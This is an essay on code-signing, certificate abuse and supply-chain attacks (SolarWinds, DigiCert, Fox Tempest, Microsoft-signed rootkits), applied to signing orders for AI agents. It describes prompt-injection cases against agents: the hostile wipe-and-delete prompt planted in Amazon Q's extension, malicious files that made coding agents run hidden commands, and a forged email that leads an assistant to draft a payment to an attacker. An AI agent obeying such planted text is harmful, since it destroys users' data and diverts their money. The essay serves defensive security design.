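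OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) describes how, on 31 March, an automated job used in signing the company's macOS apps downloaded and ran a compromised version of Axios. The job had access to the signing certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, Codex CLI and Atlas, and to the key needed to use it. It also had the credentials for notarisation, in which Apple scans an app and approves it for use on Macs. With both, an attacker could have distributed malicious software that looked like a genuine OpenAI app.

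OpenAI concluded that the attackers probably did not get the certificate, based on when the malicious code ran and when the job received the certificate. It did not publish the timings, so outsiders cannot check this conclusion. It also reported finding no misuse of the certificate and no changes to its published software, and said it recognised every notarisation made with the exposed credentials.

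The cause was a mistake in the job's configuration. The job referred to an outside component by a floating tag, a label such as "version 1" that can point to different code over time, instead of by a hash that identifies the exact code. OpenAI had also set no minimum age for new packages. Even a one-day minimum would have kept out the package, which disappeared after three hours.

OpenAI thought the certificate had probably not been stolen, but treated it as compromised and withdrew it in stages. It first published new versions of its apps under a new certificate and worked with Apple to block any new notarisation under the old one. By default, macOS would then refuse to open a new fake app signed with the old certificate, unless the user deliberately bypassed the warning. OpenAI scheduled full revocation for 8 May, four weeks after its 10 April announcement, because immediate revocation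 might have stopped users from downloading its genuine older apps or opening them for the first time. It planned to revoke sooner if it saw signs of misuse. In the Apple developer forum thread *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, a user complained that Codex had ended up in the bin, and an Apple engineer replied with a link to OpenAI's notice.

Five days after the revocation date, the company announced another incident. Attackers had put malicious code in packages from TanStack, another free software project, and it had reached two employees' computers. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the attackers extracted a limited amount of credential material from code repositories those employees could access. The repositories contained signing certificates for several OpenAI products. OpenAI again found no malicious software signed with its certificates, but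 it replaced them and scheduled the old macOS certificate's revocation for 12 June.

After the Axios incident, OpenAI had begun adding protections, including a minimum age for packages, but these protections had not yet reached the two computers. The first repair had focused on the signing job and left copies of signing material exposed elsewhere. Protecting the signing service is also not enough to secure an instruction key if the key is in a repository that employees can open from their laptops.

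### Forgery without theft

The makers of Flame, spyware that researchers discovered in 2012, forged a Microsoft certificate without stealing Microsoft's key. They used a hash collision, which is a pair of different inputs with the same hash.

One of Microsoft's licensing services still signed certificates using MD5, an old hash function with known weaknesses. The attackers behind Flame prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash. The service signed the first, an ordinary licensing certificate, and its signature was equally valid for the second, which let the attackers sign Windows software with their own key. Flame could then pose as a Windows update to other computers on the same network. Microsoft had several years' warning, since researchers had published MD5 collisions in 2004 and used one to forge a CA certificate in 2008.

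Google DeepMind's November 2026 results on 1,024-bit RSA concern the signature algorithm rather than the hash function. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, describes two papers. In the first, DeepMind's AI agents repeated a laboratory attack from September and reduced the computing needed to forge one signature from 1,380 years on a single processor core to 391 years. The calculation took 3.2 days on a large cluster. The agents used a software simulation of a signing device and a test case chosen in advance, and the paper reports no attack on a system in use.

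The attack requires about four billion responses from a signing service that accepts data of the attacker's choosing, and it does not recover the signing key. At 1,000 responses a second, collecting them would take more than six weeks, which gives the owner time to notice. The attack as described fails if the signing device computes the message's hash itself.

The second paper deals with factoring, which does reveal the key, as splitting 33 into 3 and 11 revealed the toy key. It estimates that an attacker could break each additional 1,024-bit key with about a thirtieth of the usual work, after preparation that takes as much work as breaking one key. Nobody has yet implemented the method. NIST already forbids new signatures with keys this short, although it allows verifiers to check old ones.

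Later that month, false claims spread on social media that AI had broken RSA. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the papers Anthropic then released did not concern RSA. One described new ways for a future quantum computer to attack two post-quantum standards, including the signature standard ML-DSA, but doing so would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. In July, Anthropic had reported a more practical weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. Doubling HAWK's key size would compensate but remove much of the scheme's appeal. No production system was affected.

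Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the National Security Agency has urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they too advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. An instruction channel built today should therefore let its owner change algorithms and stop accepting the old ones, because Flame exploited an obsolete algorithm that Microsoft had left in use.

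### Keys that must be available all day

A company that releases software once a month can keep its signing key in a hardware security module with no network connection, lock the module in a safe, and require two people to take it out for each release. An intruder on the company's network then cannot reach the key, and staff have time to examine each release before signing it. Many publishers now release software too often for this. OpenAI's automated job needed access to its signing key, and the malicious version of Axios ran in the same job.

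A key that signs every instruction has to be online. Suppose a company has 200 agents that each receive 50 instructions a day. The signing service must produce 10,000 signatures a day, about one every nine seconds, and no one can read each instruction first. Even if a hardware module held the key, an intruder who took over a program with permission to request signatures could get a false instruction signed, and one among 10,000 would be hard to spot. Replacing the key is also risky, because a mistake could leave all 200 agents unable to accept instructions. Microsoft stopped replacing its token-signing keys after an outage of that kind.

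However, much of what an agent needs to know changes rarely. A company might let its payment agent pay only approved suppliers, up to $1,000 per payment and $20,000 a day, and bar it from opening payroll records. It could sign this policy with an offline key and revise it a few times a year. "Pay invoice 17" is a live order, so a manager would sign it with an online key. The verifier would accept the order only if its signature was valid and the payment complied with the policy.

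A thief with the online key could then send at most $20,000 a day, and only to approved suppliers. Without the daily limit, the thief could order any number of $1,000 payments. The verifier must also keep its own running total, since a thief could put a false one in the signed order.

The offline key can also limit how long a stolen online key remains useful. If the offline key certifies each online key for only one week, a thief can use a stolen key for at most a week, unless they also steal the next one, but staff must then open the safe every week. CAs similarly reserve their root keys for certifying the CAs below them.

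Offline policies make agents less flexible. A legitimate bill for $5,000 would have to wait until two people opened the safe and signed an exception. A company that found this too slow might raise the limit to $50,000, but a thief with the online key could then use the higher limit too. For research or coding agents, whose work is hard to predict, an offline policy could forbid a few dangerous actions but would have to leave most decisions to live orders.

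The policy also protects nothing unless the verifier enforces it. Microsoft had intended its 2016 key for consumer accounts only, but its mail servers accepted tokens signed with that key to access State Department email accounts.

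## Certificates and approvals given to the wrong party

An attacker who cannot steal a publisher's signing key can generate a new key and get a certificate authority (CA) to certify it. There is no theft to discover, and the signature passes every check because the CA did issue the certificate. Much the same happens when an operating system's maker reviews a harmful program, approves it and signs it with the maker's own key.

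### Sorting three million malicious files

Zhao and colleagues studied how attackers obtain signatures. They began with 6.9 million files from VirusShare, a public collection of malicious software, and kept the 176,968 that were signed Windows programs. A security company supplied another 3.8 million signed files that its systems had flagged. The researchers then removed duplicates and kept only files that at least three antivirus engines flagged as malicious, which left 3,216,113. More than half of these were adware and other unwanted programs, which are less harmful than outright malware.

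The files carried 43,286 different certificates, which the researchers sorted by five kinds of abuse. Some attackers attach a malformed signature or one copied from another program, so it does not match the file. Others create their own root certificate, which no computer trusts. Windows warns users about both, but not when an attacker has stolen a publisher's signing key, obtained a certificate in the name of a real company or person, or obtained one for a company that does not exist.

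Microsoft's signature checker was enough to identify the abuses that trigger warnings. For the rest, the researchers relied on the CAs' revocation notices, some of which give a reason. "Key compromise" meant a stolen key. "Privilege withdrawn" meant that the attacker had obtained the certificate from the CA, so the researchers looked up the named company in OpenCorporates, a database of company registrations. If they found it, they concluded that the attacker had used a real company's identity, and if not, they classed the identity as fake. They then gave the same label to other certificates with the same public key or a nearly identical name.

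| Kind of abuse | Files | Certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid signature | 1,287,115 | 20,672 |
| Certificate from an untrusted root | 15,035 | 8,259 |
| Stolen signing key | 21,991 | 284 |
| Stolen identity | 3,070 | 193 |
| Fake identity | 1,480 | 125 |
| Certificate from a trusted CA, cause unknown | 1,887,730 | 22,650 |
| Total | 3,216,113 | 43,286 |

Some files and certificates appear in more than one row, so the rows add up to more than the totals.

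The cause is unknown for 97% of the 23,252 certificates from trusted CAs, usually because the CA had not revoked the certificate or had not published a usable reason. Among the 602 with a known cause, attackers had used a stolen or fake identity to get 318 and had stolen the key for 284. These proportions may not hold for the rest because, for example, a CA might report a customer's stolen key more readily than its own failure to check an applicant. The split between stolen and fake identities is approximate, because OpenCorporates covered only 90% of a sample of 50 companies the researchers checked by hand.

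Malware signed with stolen keys took the longest to detect, an average of 66 days after signing, compared with 39 days for malware signed under fake identities and 25 days under stolen identities. The owners' own signing may help hide the abuse, since 78% of the stolen certificates were still used to sign harmless software after the theft.

### Weak identity checks

CAs confirm that an applicant exists partly by consulting government registers and commercial databases. These are less reliable in some countries than in others, but Windows accepts the resulting certificates everywhere. Among the home countries of certificate holders, Armenia ranked 85th for harmless signed software but second for certificates issued to fake identities. Slovenia ranked 35th for harmless software and second for stolen identities. Zhao and colleagues suspect that attackers choose countries where the checks are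 lax.

The CA/Browser Forum forbids CAs from issuing new certificates to anyone known to have deliberately signed suspect code. A CA can enforce this only if it recognises the applicant, and a small change in the spelling of a company's name can be enough to prevent that. In one case Sectigo, a large CA, revoked two certificates that had signed malware and then issued 16 more to the same attacker under fake identities.

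A certificate can also name a real customer while someone else holds the key. Zhao and colleagues found 251 certificates with the same public key, in 89 names from 26 countries. All the files signed with them belonged to InstallCore, an Israeli adware platform. The researchers suspect that InstallCore applied for certificates on its customers' behalf and reused one key for convenience. If so, the files appeared to come from 89 publishers when one company had signed them all.

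Choosing an expensive CA offers no obvious protection. Across the ten largest CAs, the researchers found no significant relationship between certificate price and the number of abused certificates, although ten is a small sample.

### Malicious drivers with Microsoft's signature

Windows applies stricter rules to drivers than to ordinary programs because a malicious driver can disable the security software that would have detected it. In the early 2000s Microsoft let other CAs certify driver publishers, an arrangement called cross-signing. *Advancing Windows driver security* (Waxman, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, acknowledges that these CAs vetted publishers to varying degrees and provided no assurance that the drivers were safe. Publishers also had to protect their own signing keys, and thieves stole some of them.

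Windows now requires new drivers to go through the Windows Hardware Compatibility Program. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*, a publisher first registers with an extended validation certificate, which a CA issues after investigating the company more closely than it would for other certificates. The publisher then runs compatibility tests and submits the driver with the results. Microsoft scans the driver for malware and signs it if it passes. Microsoft's *Improve kernel security* (2021) says these requirements have made it significantly harder for malicious actors to run harmful code in the core of Windows.

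The requirements establish that a driver works with Windows, that a scanner does not recognise it as malware and that its publisher has a verified name, but not what the driver is for. In June 2021, Karsten Hahn of the security company G DATA found that Microsoft had signed a family of malicious drivers called Netfilter. Cimpanu's *Microsoft admits to signing a malicious rootkit driver* reports that these drivers redirected a computer's internet traffic and waited for commands from a server in China. Legitimate networking software also redirects traffic, and a scan of the submitted file could not show which commands the server would send later.

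Microsoft said Netfilter's makers wanted to disguise their location in online games and might also have used the driver to take over other players' accounts. Microsoft suspended the account that submitted the drivers. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Refining Third-Party Driver Vetting Processes After Signing Malicious Rootkit* (2021) reported that the company was also revising its approval process. Four months after Netfilter, the security company Bitdefender disclosed FiveSys, another driver that came through the programme. FiveSys stole online gamers' passwords and hijacked their purchases, according to Trend Micro's *Hunting for a New Stealthy Universal Rootkit Loader*.

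POORTRY, which came to light in 2022, was more dangerous because it was built to shut down security software. Attackers used Microsoft-signed drivers of this kind against telecommunications, outsourcing and financial companies, according to SentinelOne's *Driving Through Defenses*. Klopsch, a researcher at the security company Sophos, writes that POORTRY's makers got Microsoft's signature through attestation signing, a process that does not require compatibility test results.

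It is less clear how the attackers met the identity requirement. Sophos' *Microsoft revokes malicious drivers in Patch Tuesday culling* says that Microsoft signs a driver only for a registered vendor with an extended validation certificate, and describes some of the 2022 signatures as mysteriously valid. Cimpanu writes that attackers usually buy stolen certificates or access to hacked vendor accounts on criminal markets. An attacker who did that would have passed the identity check under someone else's name. POORTRY's makers kept developing the tool after Microsoft closed the loophole they had used.

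By 2023, attackers were also using the exception for old certificates that had made NVIDIA's leaked keys useful. Microsoft had never tested the cross-signed drivers that the exception covered. Check Point Research later described a campaign that used a legitimate old driver with a known security flaw, and found more than 2,500 variants of that driver with valid signatures. Microsoft's list of dangerous drivers did not include the version the attackers used.

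Microsoft ended the cross-signing programme in 2021, but Windows continued to trust many drivers signed under it until April 2026. Since then, supported versions of Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025 have been moving to a policy that accepts only drivers signed through Microsoft's current programme and a list of reputable older ones. Each computer first enters a trial period, which on Windows 11 lasts at least 100 hours of use and three restarts. If a driver that the policy would block loads during that time, the trial starts again. This avoids disabling hardware still in use, but a computer that regularly loads an untrusted driver, even a malicious one, remains unprotected by the policy.

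The new policy removes most of the old exception. It would not have stopped Netfilter, FiveSys or POORTRY, because those drivers carried the signature the policy requires.

### Fox Tempest

In data that ended in 2024, Zhao and colleagues found relatively little malware signed with certificates from Microsoft, and suggested that the company might be highly effective at preventing abuse. From May 2025, a criminal group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest used one of the company's services to sign malware for paying customers.

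The service, Artifact Signing, lets software developers sign programs through Microsoft's cloud after an identity check. Its certificates last only 72 hours. Microsoft believes Fox Tempest very likely passed the check with stolen identities from the United States and Canada. The group opened hundreds of accounts and created more than a thousand certificates. Its customers uploaded malicious files to a website and got them back with valid signatures. They paid between $5,000 and $9,000, and those who paid more moved up the queue.

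One customer, the ransomware group Vanilla Tempest, had Fox Tempest sign fake installers for Microsoft Teams, then bought advertisements that led people searching for Teams to download them. The installers gave the attackers remote access to the victims' computers, and in some cases the group then deployed Rhysida, ransomware that encrypts and steals files. Investigators also traced cryptocurrency payments that linked Fox Tempest to criminals who spread the Akira, INC and Qilin ransomware. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* says that the service earned millions and that its customers infected thousands of machines.

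The 72-hour limit would hinder someone who had stolen a signing key, but Fox Tempest's operators could use their accounts to request another certificate. Expiry also did not necessarily disable the malware, because a timestamped signature can remain valid after its certificate expires. The weekly certificates suggested in the previous section for online instruction keys have the same weakness, because the issuer may certify an impostor again every week.

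In May 2026, Microsoft sued Fox Tempest in a New York federal court, seized its website and took hundreds of its virtual machines offline. Microsoft had already revoked more than a thousand of the group's certificates. Fox Tempest responded by trying to move its customers to a different signing service.

The abuse continued after the disruption, though not necessarily by the same group. Rogue Authority's *A signed “photo” that installs Python* (2026), an analysis produced by the AI agent Claude, describes a remote-access program disguised as a photograph. The program carried a Microsoft certificate in the name of a Dublin company, valid from 10 to 13 November 2026. Microsoft revoked the certificate and backdated the revocation to the moment of issue.

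At the end of that month, Rogue Authority's *Five layers deep* (2026) described malware that searched victims' computers for cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers had signed part of it with a new extended validation certificate issued to a Norwegian chiropractic practice. If the attackers applied in the practice's name, the CA could have confirmed that the business existed and had an address without asking why it needed to sign software.

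### The DigiCert breach

DigiCert, a leading certificate authority, lost control of certificates in April 2026 even though the customers who had ordered them were genuine. SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revokes Certificates After Support Portal Hack* reports that on 2 April an attacker contacted the company's support staff by chat and sent malware disguised as a customer's screenshot. The malware infected two computers, and DigiCert found the first within a day but the second only on 14 April. The second computer lacked the company's security software, according to Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026).

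The attacker used this access to enter the support portal, where DigiCert's analysts could view an account as the customer would. The analysts could not place or manage orders this way, but they could see the initialization codes for approved certificates that DigiCert had not yet delivered. Anyone with the code for an approved order could collect the certificate. The attacker collected extended validation certificates in the names of several DigiCert customers.

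Hackread's *Hackers Trick DigiCert Into Issuing Certificates Used to Sign Malware* reports that DigiCert called the codes "bearer credentials", meaning that they work for whoever holds them. According to DigiCert's incident report, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), the company had not considered that an intruder might read the codes through an analyst's account. Intruders at the Dutch CA DigiNotar had taken control of its certificate-issuing system in 2011, but the attacker at DigiCert did not need to do this.

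An independent researcher exposed the breach after noticing that someone was using DigiCert certificates to sign Zhong Stealer, malware linked to cryptocurrency theft. The researcher's exchanges with DigiCert's support team also helped uncover the second infected computer. DigiCert said it was "lucky", since it might otherwise have missed that computer.

By 17 April DigiCert had revoked 60 certificates. It tied 27 of them to the attacker. People outside the company had reported 11 of these, and its own investigation had found the other 16. It revoked the remaining 33 as a precaution because it could not confirm that the customers controlled them. According to SANS, a security training organisation, DigiCert backdated the revocations of the stolen certificates to the day of issue.

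Hanspal (2026) said in a short public statement in May (*Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*) that DigiCert had quickly revoked a limited number of misissued certificates. The company revoked each one within 24 hours of identifying it, but the attacker had been inside its network for up to 12 days when the company found the second computer. DigiCert has since hidden the codes from support staff, required a second proof of identity for administrative work and restricted the file types customers can send.

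In July, the security company Expel attributed the breach to part of GoldenEyeDog, a Chinese cybercrime group. In *Reading the certificate leaves*, Walton (2026) counted 115 certificates that the group had used since 2024. The group seems to have bought most of its certificates from a criminal reseller that also supplied Russian groups. The reseller sometimes impersonated the same company in applications to several CAs, using the same documents each time. Each CA saw only the application it received, so comparing applications might have exposed the fraud sooner.

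### Certifying those who instruct agents

Suppose an industry body certifies the people and companies that may instruct AI agents, and the finance manager's payment agent obeys anyone with such a certificate. An attacker who got a certificate by impersonating a chiropractic practice could then order a payment. Windows has to accept many signers because people install software from publishers they have never dealt with. A payment agent takes orders from only a handful of people, so the company can give its verifier a list of them, and the attacker would then need a certificate in the manager's name.

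That is still possible, as DigiCert's customers discovered. If the verifier's list contains only the manager's name, the verifier will accept any valid certificate in that name, including one the attacker has obtained. If the list contains the manager's public key, the verifier will reject the attacker's signature, because the attacker signs with a different key. But whenever the manager replaces the key, someone must update the list for all 200 of the company's agents. Avoiding this work is one of the main reasons to use certificates.

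The certifying body could reduce the risk by recording the manager's public key during the identity check and refusing to certify any other. Someone who stole the collection code could then obtain the certificate but not use it, because they would not have the matching signing key. This would not have stopped Fox Tempest, whose operators submitted the applications themselves and could have supplied their own keys.

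An identity check doesn't show what applicants intend to do, even when they answer it honestly. A verified name may deter people who apply as themselves, because the certifier can investigate them and a victim can sue them. If the attacker used a stolen identity, the investigation leads to the person it was stolen from, who is also a victim.

### Approving tools and agents

A body that certifies tools for agents would face the same problem Microsoft has with drivers. A tool might, for example, read invoices and return the payee and the amount. The reviewer could confirm that the company supplying the tool exists, scan the tool for known malware and check its answers on 100 sample invoices. The tool could pass, then start returning a false payee for one large supplier six months later. The review could not have detected this unless the samples included the condition that triggers the change.

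If the tool runs on the company's own computers, the approval can include a hash of the reviewed version, and the verifier can reject any other version. But many tools run on their supplier's servers, where the company cannot see which version is running. The certifier could repeat the tests at unpredictable times, but this would not reliably catch a tool that misbehaves for only one customer.

Agents are harder to approve than tools, because their behaviour depends on the model, their instructions and the tools they can use. Changing any of these could invalidate the test results. Even a new backend version under the same model name can matter, as Leong's deletion tests showed. A certificate for an agent would therefore have to identify the configuration that the certifier tested, and the provider would have to report changes to it.

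The certificate should also state what the tests covered, in a form the verifier can use. A company might let an agent read invoices based on a compatibility certificate but require separate approval before the agent can pay them. Without that distinction, an agent that had only shown it could connect to the payment system might also be allowed to move money.

Some requests would be hard to judge even with perfect tests. A tool that deletes files or stops other programs has legitimate uses, and whether it does harm depends on who gives the order and why. The certifier cannot know this in advance, so the company still needs limits that apply each time the tool runs, such as the offline payment policy in the previous section.

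Criminals will also try harder to obtain a certificate that lets them do something more valuable. Fox Tempest's customers paid up to $9,000 for signatures that made their malware look trustworthy, and they still had to persuade victims to install it. A certificate that made payment agents at many companies obey its holder could be worth far more, so a certifier should expect some applicants to spend heavily on passing its checks.

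## Genuine signatures on tampered content

An attacker who can change software before its publisher signs it doesn't need a stolen key or a false certificate, because the publisher will sign the altered software with its own key as part of a normal release. The best-documented case is the attack on SolarWinds, whose Orion software monitors the computer networks of large organisations. In 2020 SolarWinds signed and shipped updates containing a backdoor, hidden code that lets an intruder control a machine remotely. The US government attributes the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

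### The implant on the build server

In October 2019, SolarWinds compiled, signed and released a version of Orion to which intruders had added a small piece of code that did nothing. The security company ReversingLabs concluded that the intruders were rehearsing, to see whether code they slipped in would be signed and released (The Hacker News, 2020).

CrowdStrike, a security company that helped with the investigation, describes in *SUNSPOT* the program the intruders then installed on the build server. CrowdStrike dates the program to 20 February 2020. Once a second, SUNSPOT looked for the Microsoft tool that turns source code into a finished program. When the tool started, SUNSPOT read its command from the computer's memory to find out whether it was building Orion. If so, SUNSPOT backed up one source file, InventoryManager.cs, and replaced it with an altered version, which the tool compiled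 along with everything else. When the tool finished, SUNSPOT restored the original and deleted the backup.

A failed build would have prompted developers to look for the cause, so the intruders took precautions. SUNSPOT checked the hash of the original file before replacing it, probably to make sure the altered version would fit. The added code switched off compiler warnings about itself. If the intruders signaled SUNSPOT to stop, it would first finish any replacement in progress to avoid leaving a half-altered file behind.

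The altered file existed on the server only while a build was running. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* says the intruders never modified the company's source code repository, so a developer who reviewed every line there would have found nothing wrong.

Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate* describes a backdoor of almost 4,000 lines and concludes that the intruders inserted it before the signing stage. SolarWinds signed one of the altered files on 24 March 2020, according to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). The certificate correctly named SolarWinds as the signer, so the certificate authority had made no mistake.

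### Who received the update and who was attacked

CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020) points out that administrators commonly give Orion wide access to the networks it monitors, which made it a valuable target. The backdoor stayed inactive for 12 to 14 days after installation, so a customer who tested the update for a week would have seen no sign of it. It then looked for security tools and, if it found none that its makers wanted to avoid, contacted a web address that encoded the name of the victim's network. The intruders could use these names to choose which victims to pursue. The backdoor disguised its traffic as Orion's own reports to SolarWinds.

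Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version. SolarWinds estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them through the backdoor. Some customers never installed the update, and others ran it on servers with no internet connection. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021) put the total at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies compromised as of February 2021. That total may include victims the intruders reached in other ways, since CISA found that they had also guessed passwords. On either count, well under 1% of those who downloaded the backdoor suffered a further attack. This is largely because the intruders were selective, and they could have done far more damage.

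The operation went unnoticed for a long time. SolarWinds found signs that the intruders had been in its systems for at least nine months before the October 2019 rehearsal. The intruders removed their code from the build environment in June 2020, but the updates they had altered stayed in use. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* describes two customer complaints that, in hindsight, may have been related to the attack. The company investigated the first with the customer and two outside security firms, and none of them found the backdoor.

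GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021) recounts that FireEye, a security company, discovered the attack after detecting an intrusion into its own network in November 2020. SolarWinds learned of it on 12 December, almost nine months after signing the file that FireEye analysed. The next day CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect affected Orion systems. By 15 December Microsoft and other companies had redirected the backdoor's web address to one that made the backdoor shut down. This did not remove intruders who were already using other ways into a network.

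### Forged logins inside the victims' networks

One of those ways was to steal more signing keys. Many organisations run their own login service, with its own token-signing key. After gaining administrator rights inside a victim's network, the intruders stole this key and signed tokens that let them read employees' email, as Storm-0558 did in 2023 with Microsoft's key. CISA called these tokens "unauthorized but valid".

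Each stolen key belonged to one victim, so a token forged with it worked only for that organisation. But disconnecting Orion did not invalidate the key.

CISA suggested looking for tokens that were valid for 24 hours instead of the usual one hour, or that matched no login in the login service's records.

A tampered update could reach an AI instruction channel by the same path. If it ran on the machine that signs orders for a company's agents, the intruder could have that machine sign false orders, or copy the key and sign them elsewhere. The update and all the false orders would have genuine signatures.

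### 3CX

In 2023 one tampered program led to the compromise of another. An employee of 3CX, which makes business phone software, had installed X_Trader, a trading program from Trading Technologies, on a personal computer. Trading Technologies had retired X_Trader in 2020 but still offered it on its website in 2022. Attackers had altered the installer, and SecurityWeek reports that it carried a signature made with a certificate valid until October 2022.

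The altered program gave the attackers control of the employee's computer and access to the employee's work password. Two days later they were inside 3CX's network, and they eventually reached the servers that built its Windows and Mac software. Krebs on Security (2023) quotes the security firm Mandiant as saying it had never seen one software supply chain attack lead to another.

Axios' *North Korea-linked 3CX supply chain attack was actually two attacks* (2023) reports that 3CX claimed 600,000 business customers, but the attackers, whom researchers linked to North Korea, targeted only a handful of cryptocurrency firms. Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack* reports that Trading Technologies objected to the term "supply chain attack" because it had never supplied software to 3CX. That makes the case more worrying, because a review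 of 3CX's suppliers would not have included Trading Technologies' X_Trader.

### A hostile prompt in Amazon's coding agent

In July 2025, an official Amazon release of the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, contained hostile instructions written for an AI agent. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the extension's build system held an access token with overly broad permissions. An intruder used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

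The code contained a prompt telling an agent to wipe the user's computer and delete their cloud resources, as 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* first reported. The code ran whenever the extension started and was meant to pass the prompt to Amazon's command-line agent. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, a syntax error made that call fail. Amazon found no changes to customers' systems. It replaced the credentials, withdrew the release and published a clean version, 1.85.0.

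SC Media reports that the intruder told 404 Media the defect was deliberate and the aim was to see whether Amazon would admit to poor security. Outsiders can't check whether the defect was deliberate. Since the prompt never reached the agent, the incident also doesn't show whether the model would have followed it.

Amazon's bulletin does not discuss signatures. But Amazon released the hostile version through its normal process, so a valid Amazon signature would only have confirmed where it came from. The attack also needed little hostile code. The agent already had the tools to delete files, so the intruder had to supply only a few sentences and a way to deliver them.

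### Rebuilding software to check it

Software publishers can detect the kind of tampering that SolarWinds suffered by having independent parties compile the same program on their own machines and compare the hashes of the results. This requires the build to be reproducible. According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical copy.

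If two outside organisations had compiled the Orion source in March 2020, their copies would have matched each other but not the one from SolarWinds' build server, because SUNSPOT was running only there. The mismatch would have given SolarWinds a reason to withhold its signature, though it would not have identified the culprit. The same comparison could have exposed the attackers' rehearsal in October 2019.

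Most software needs some work before this is possible. GNU's *Reproducible Builds* explains that untampered builds of the same code often differ because the finished file records the build time, the user's name or the build folder. Unless developers remove such differences, someone has to investigate each one to rule out an attack. The Apache Software Foundation, which publishes free software, requires reproducible builds from projects that want an automated system to build and sign their releases. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and compares the results. An intruder would have to take over all three, although they still belong to one company.

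Rebuilding would not have caught the prompt in Amazon's extension, because the intruder had changed the repository itself and every honest builder would have reproduced the hostile text exactly. Rebuilding also fails if all the builders download the same malicious component, such as the version of Axios that reached OpenAI's signing job.

Signed records of how a package was published have a similar limit. *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026), by a developer whom the same attackers had targeted, describes how they tricked the Axios maintainer into installing malware, then published through the maintainer's logged-in browser. The article argues that a signed record would have named the maintainer without showing that someone else was controlling the browser.

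### What would correspond for an instruction

An instruction such as "pay invoice 17" isn't compiled, so the simplest equivalent of a second build is to check the text again. If a separate signing device displays the message it is about to sign, the manager can see whether malicious software on the laptop has changed 17 to 71. To hide the change, the attacker would have to control the device as well.

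A company could also have two programs on separate machines prepare the order independently. Each would take invoice 17 from the accounts system, look up the supplier and write the payee and amount in a fixed format. If both produced "$85 to P-UTIL-001", their hashes would match. Without a fixed format, two uncompromised programs might write "pay invoice 17" and "settle invoice 17", which mean the same thing but have different hashes.

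Matching text still proves less about an instruction than matching files prove about a program. A program's file contains the rules for handling whatever the program reads, while a signed sentence leaves those rules to the model. "Pay the electricity bill" might lead an agent to search the inbox, choose between two bills and decide whether to believe an email announcing new bank details, and the signature covers none of those choices. If two companies signed the same sentence, their agents could make different payments because they use different models or read different emails.

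Ordinary software also depends on unsigned input. The Orion backdoor, for example, took its orders from the attackers' server. But the code that listened for those orders was in the signed file, so a clean build would have lacked it and had a different hash. An agent is open to outside orders without any added code, because it already reads text and acts on it. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledged that malicious files could make Amazon's coding agents run commands without asking the user to confirm. In some cases, invisible characters could hide the commands from a person looking at the file.

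The signer could include more in the signature, such as the model's version and a hash of every document the agent may read. An auditor could then reconstruct what the agent had available. However, a poisoned email would also have a correct hash, which would show that the agent read that email but not whether it should have believed it.

*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) proposes tracking where each part of an order came from. In its example, a company approves a payment to a merchant identified by a short name, and a program then replaces that name with a bank account number. If an attacker controls that program, it can insert the attacker's account number and sign the result. Checks on the signature and the type of action would both pass, because the signature is valid and the action is still a payment.

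The system requires separate signed evidence from a trusted directory that the account belongs to the merchant. It also labels values from outside sources, such as emails. An outside value can enter a protected field, such as the payee, only if a trusted party has approved that exact value for that task.

The system allowed no harmful actions in 2,560 simulated attacks, while the best of the less complete versions allowed harmful actions in 65.6% of them. It completed all 700 legitimate tasks and referred all 200 ambiguous ones for a decision. Zheng and Yang say these tests check whether the program follows its rules and do not estimate how well it would stop real attackers. They also assume the directory and the approving party give true information.

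Comparing an agent's action with the signed order therefore establishes less when the order leaves more open. If the order specifies the invoice, the payee and the sum, a program can check the agent's payment against it, as in the signed plans that Weng and colleagues designed. If the order is to "deal with this month's bills", there is no single correct payment to compare with, and the model and the contents of the inbox largely determine what the agent does.

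### The assistant that drafts the order

Suppose the finance manager uses an assistant agent to read incoming mail and prepare orders. A forged email, apparently from the electricity supplier, gives a new bank account for invoice 17. The assistant drafts an order to pay $85 to that account. The manager reads the draft on a device that displays it correctly, notices nothing odd and signs it. The payment agent verifies the signature and sends the money to the attacker.

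Whether anyone tampered with this order is debatable. SolarWinds had correct source code, and the altered build departed from it, but this order had no version earlier than the assistant's draft, and the manager signed exactly what the screen showed. Even without an AI, the manager might have read the forged email and made the same mistake, as happens in ordinary invoice fraud.

It is better to compare the draft with what the manager had asked for. If the manager told the assistant to pay the supplier as usual, the case belongs with SolarWinds, because the draft departs from that request much as the altered build departed from the source. The new account number was visible, but that was little protection because few people remember a supplier's account number.

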